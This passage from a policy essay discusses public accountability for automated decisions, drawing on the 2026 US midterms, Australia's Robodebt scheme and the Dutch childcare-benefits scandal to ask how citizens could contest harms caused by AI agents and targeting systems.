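It is also hard to tell how much AI mattered in the November elections. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) treats the Democratic victory partly as a rejection of the AI industry. Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio campaigned on voters' unease about data centres and beat Republican incumbents. In South Carolina, a political group close to the industry spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

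*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. A super PAC can spend unlimited money on elections but can't coordinate that spending with a candidate. Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules and has ties to Anthropic, called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

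Those results don't show that AI changed many votes, because Democrats were doing well across the country and Republicans with no industry money lost too. Candidates whom the industry's main network had backed in primaries also won. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner, 2026) considers ballot questions about AI and AI's role in voters' decisions. Ballot questions are better evidence, since people voting on a data centre are voting on the data centre itself. However, they may oppose it because of their electricity bills and have no view on targeting software.

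Politicians may respond anyway if they believe that AI cost their colleagues seats. In early December, a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign, with a budget of at least $1 million, to halt all development of the most advanced models, according to the Associated Press. The group modeled its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, which brought perhaps a million people to a rally in New York in 1982. The House passed a freeze resolution the next year, but it wasn't binding and no freeze followed.

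### Robodebt

Citizens have forced governments to pay for unlawful automated decisions. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that people on benefits had reported with their tax records. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax records often gave only a yearly total, so the system spread that total evenly across the fortnights.

Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. The system divides A$26,000 by 26, records income of A$1,000 for every fortnight, and bills her for benefits she was entitled to. A yearly average can't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, as a lawyer explains in LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. The student then has to find old payslips to disprove the debt.

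The pilot began in early 2015, and by the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how the scheme continued even though tribunals repeatedly ruled against income averaging in individual cases. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, the same month lawyers filed a class action. In 2020 it agreed to settle and cancelled the debts. ZDNet's *Federal Court approves AU$112m compensation in settlement for robo-debt failure* reports A$751 million in refunds and about A$1.76 billion in withdrawn debts. The A$112 million in compensation came to about A$280 for each of roughly 400,000 people, before legal costs.

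Votes mattered as well as lawsuits. In its 2022 election campaign, Labor promised a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, and it set one up after winning. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme could compel witnesses to answer questions. Its 2023 report found that the averaging was inaccurate and broke the income rules in the social security act.

Lawyers then reopened the settlement and obtained another A$475 million, which a court approved in June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, payments based on individual assessments are expected to start in mid-2028, more than 11 years after the early criticism.

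Officials faced much lighter consequences. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 people had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Two former department heads accounted for 25 of the breaches. One of them, Kathryn Campbell, had failed to respond sufficiently when employees blew the whistle in 2017, and the government kept sending out debt notices. The commission named both but couldn't punish them because they had left. It recommended reprimands, fines or demotions for the four officials still serving, but one retired before being punished.

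An anti-corruption inquiry later found that two officials had intentionally misled colleagues or the ombudsman, but it didn't refer either of them for prosecution. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that key admissions from the investigation aren't admissible in a criminal trial. Forcing people to answer may therefore reveal more about what happened but make it harder to punish anyone. Felicity de Somerville, whose bank account the government had taken A$11,500 from, called the decision "grossly disappointing", according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

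### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, often over small errors in their paperwork, and demanded that they repay years of childcare benefits. It also chose applications for extra checks using a risk model in which one factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Some parents complained after losing their benefits in 2014. The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017, and reporters and members of parliament kept asking for documents. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry condemned the treatment of the parents, and the government promised each victim at least €30,000.

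| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From early complaints to a general remedy | About four years (2016 to 2020) | About six years (2014 to 2020) |
| People affected | 433,000, by a minister's count | Over 43,000 recognised victims, from 69,000 applicants |
| Paid or agreed | A$751 million in refunds; A$587 million in compensation | Over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025 |
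| Political consequences | Apology from the prime minister in 2020; royal commission | The cabinet resigned in January 2021 |
| Personal penalties | Workplace sanctions for a few officials | No prosecutions of officials |

The cabinet's resignation was a political sanction, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election two months later and stayed in office until 2024. Prosecutors had decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

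The government finished its main assessments only at the end of 2025. Parents received about €40,400 on average, according to answers published by the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026). Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) reports that about 19,000 parents had claimed for further losses, such as a home or a job, and that 3,300 of them had received compensation by March 2026. Clearing one committee's queue would have taken another 15 years, so the government asked parents to choose a faster route. In November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one affected parent's children, according to a question that Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti put to the government in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

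Compensating so many people so quickly also led to mistakes. Sources told the newspaper NRC that the government had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). If the sources are right, at least €600 million went to the wrong people, and real victims waited longer as a result.

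### Why these cases were easier to prove

Robodebt's victims got a letter that named an agency and an amount, which they could check against their payslips. The method was simple arithmetic that a lawyer could compare with the statute, and the same mistake affected many people. The Dutch risk model was harder to examine, and parents often couldn't find out why the authority had selected them. But they didn't need to understand the model to show that a demand for repayment was wrong.

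The patient with the missing allergy gets no letter when an agent merges her file. If the agent is erratic, she may also be the only person with that error, which makes it harder to find others to complain with. Neighbours of the bombed clinic know about the strike at once, but they have no record that connects the missile to a database entry or a model. A duty to notify people when an agent changes their records would give the patient roughly the notice that Robodebt's victims had, but nothing as simple would work for a secret targeting system.

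Public pressure is therefore best at exposing harm. Citizens can usually trace the harm to a company or ministry, but only an insider or a body that can compel evidence is likely to trace it to a particular official. Public pressure helps most when citizens can cite an existing standard. Australians could cite the social security act, whereas people who object to an eight-second approval have only a phrase like "appropriate levels of human judgment". Voters can remove a government and employees can make a company lose a contract, but neither group can make a particular commander explain a strike.

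Voters are also more likely to act for themselves than for strangers. Robodebt's victims lived in the country whose government had harmed them, and most could vote there. The parents in Minab can't vote in American elections. They can request the Pentagon's records, since the US Freedom of Information Act is open to foreigners. If the Pentagon refuses, they depend on American reporters, the committees that Democrats will control from January, and American voters, who may have been thinking about data centres rather than Minab when they voted.
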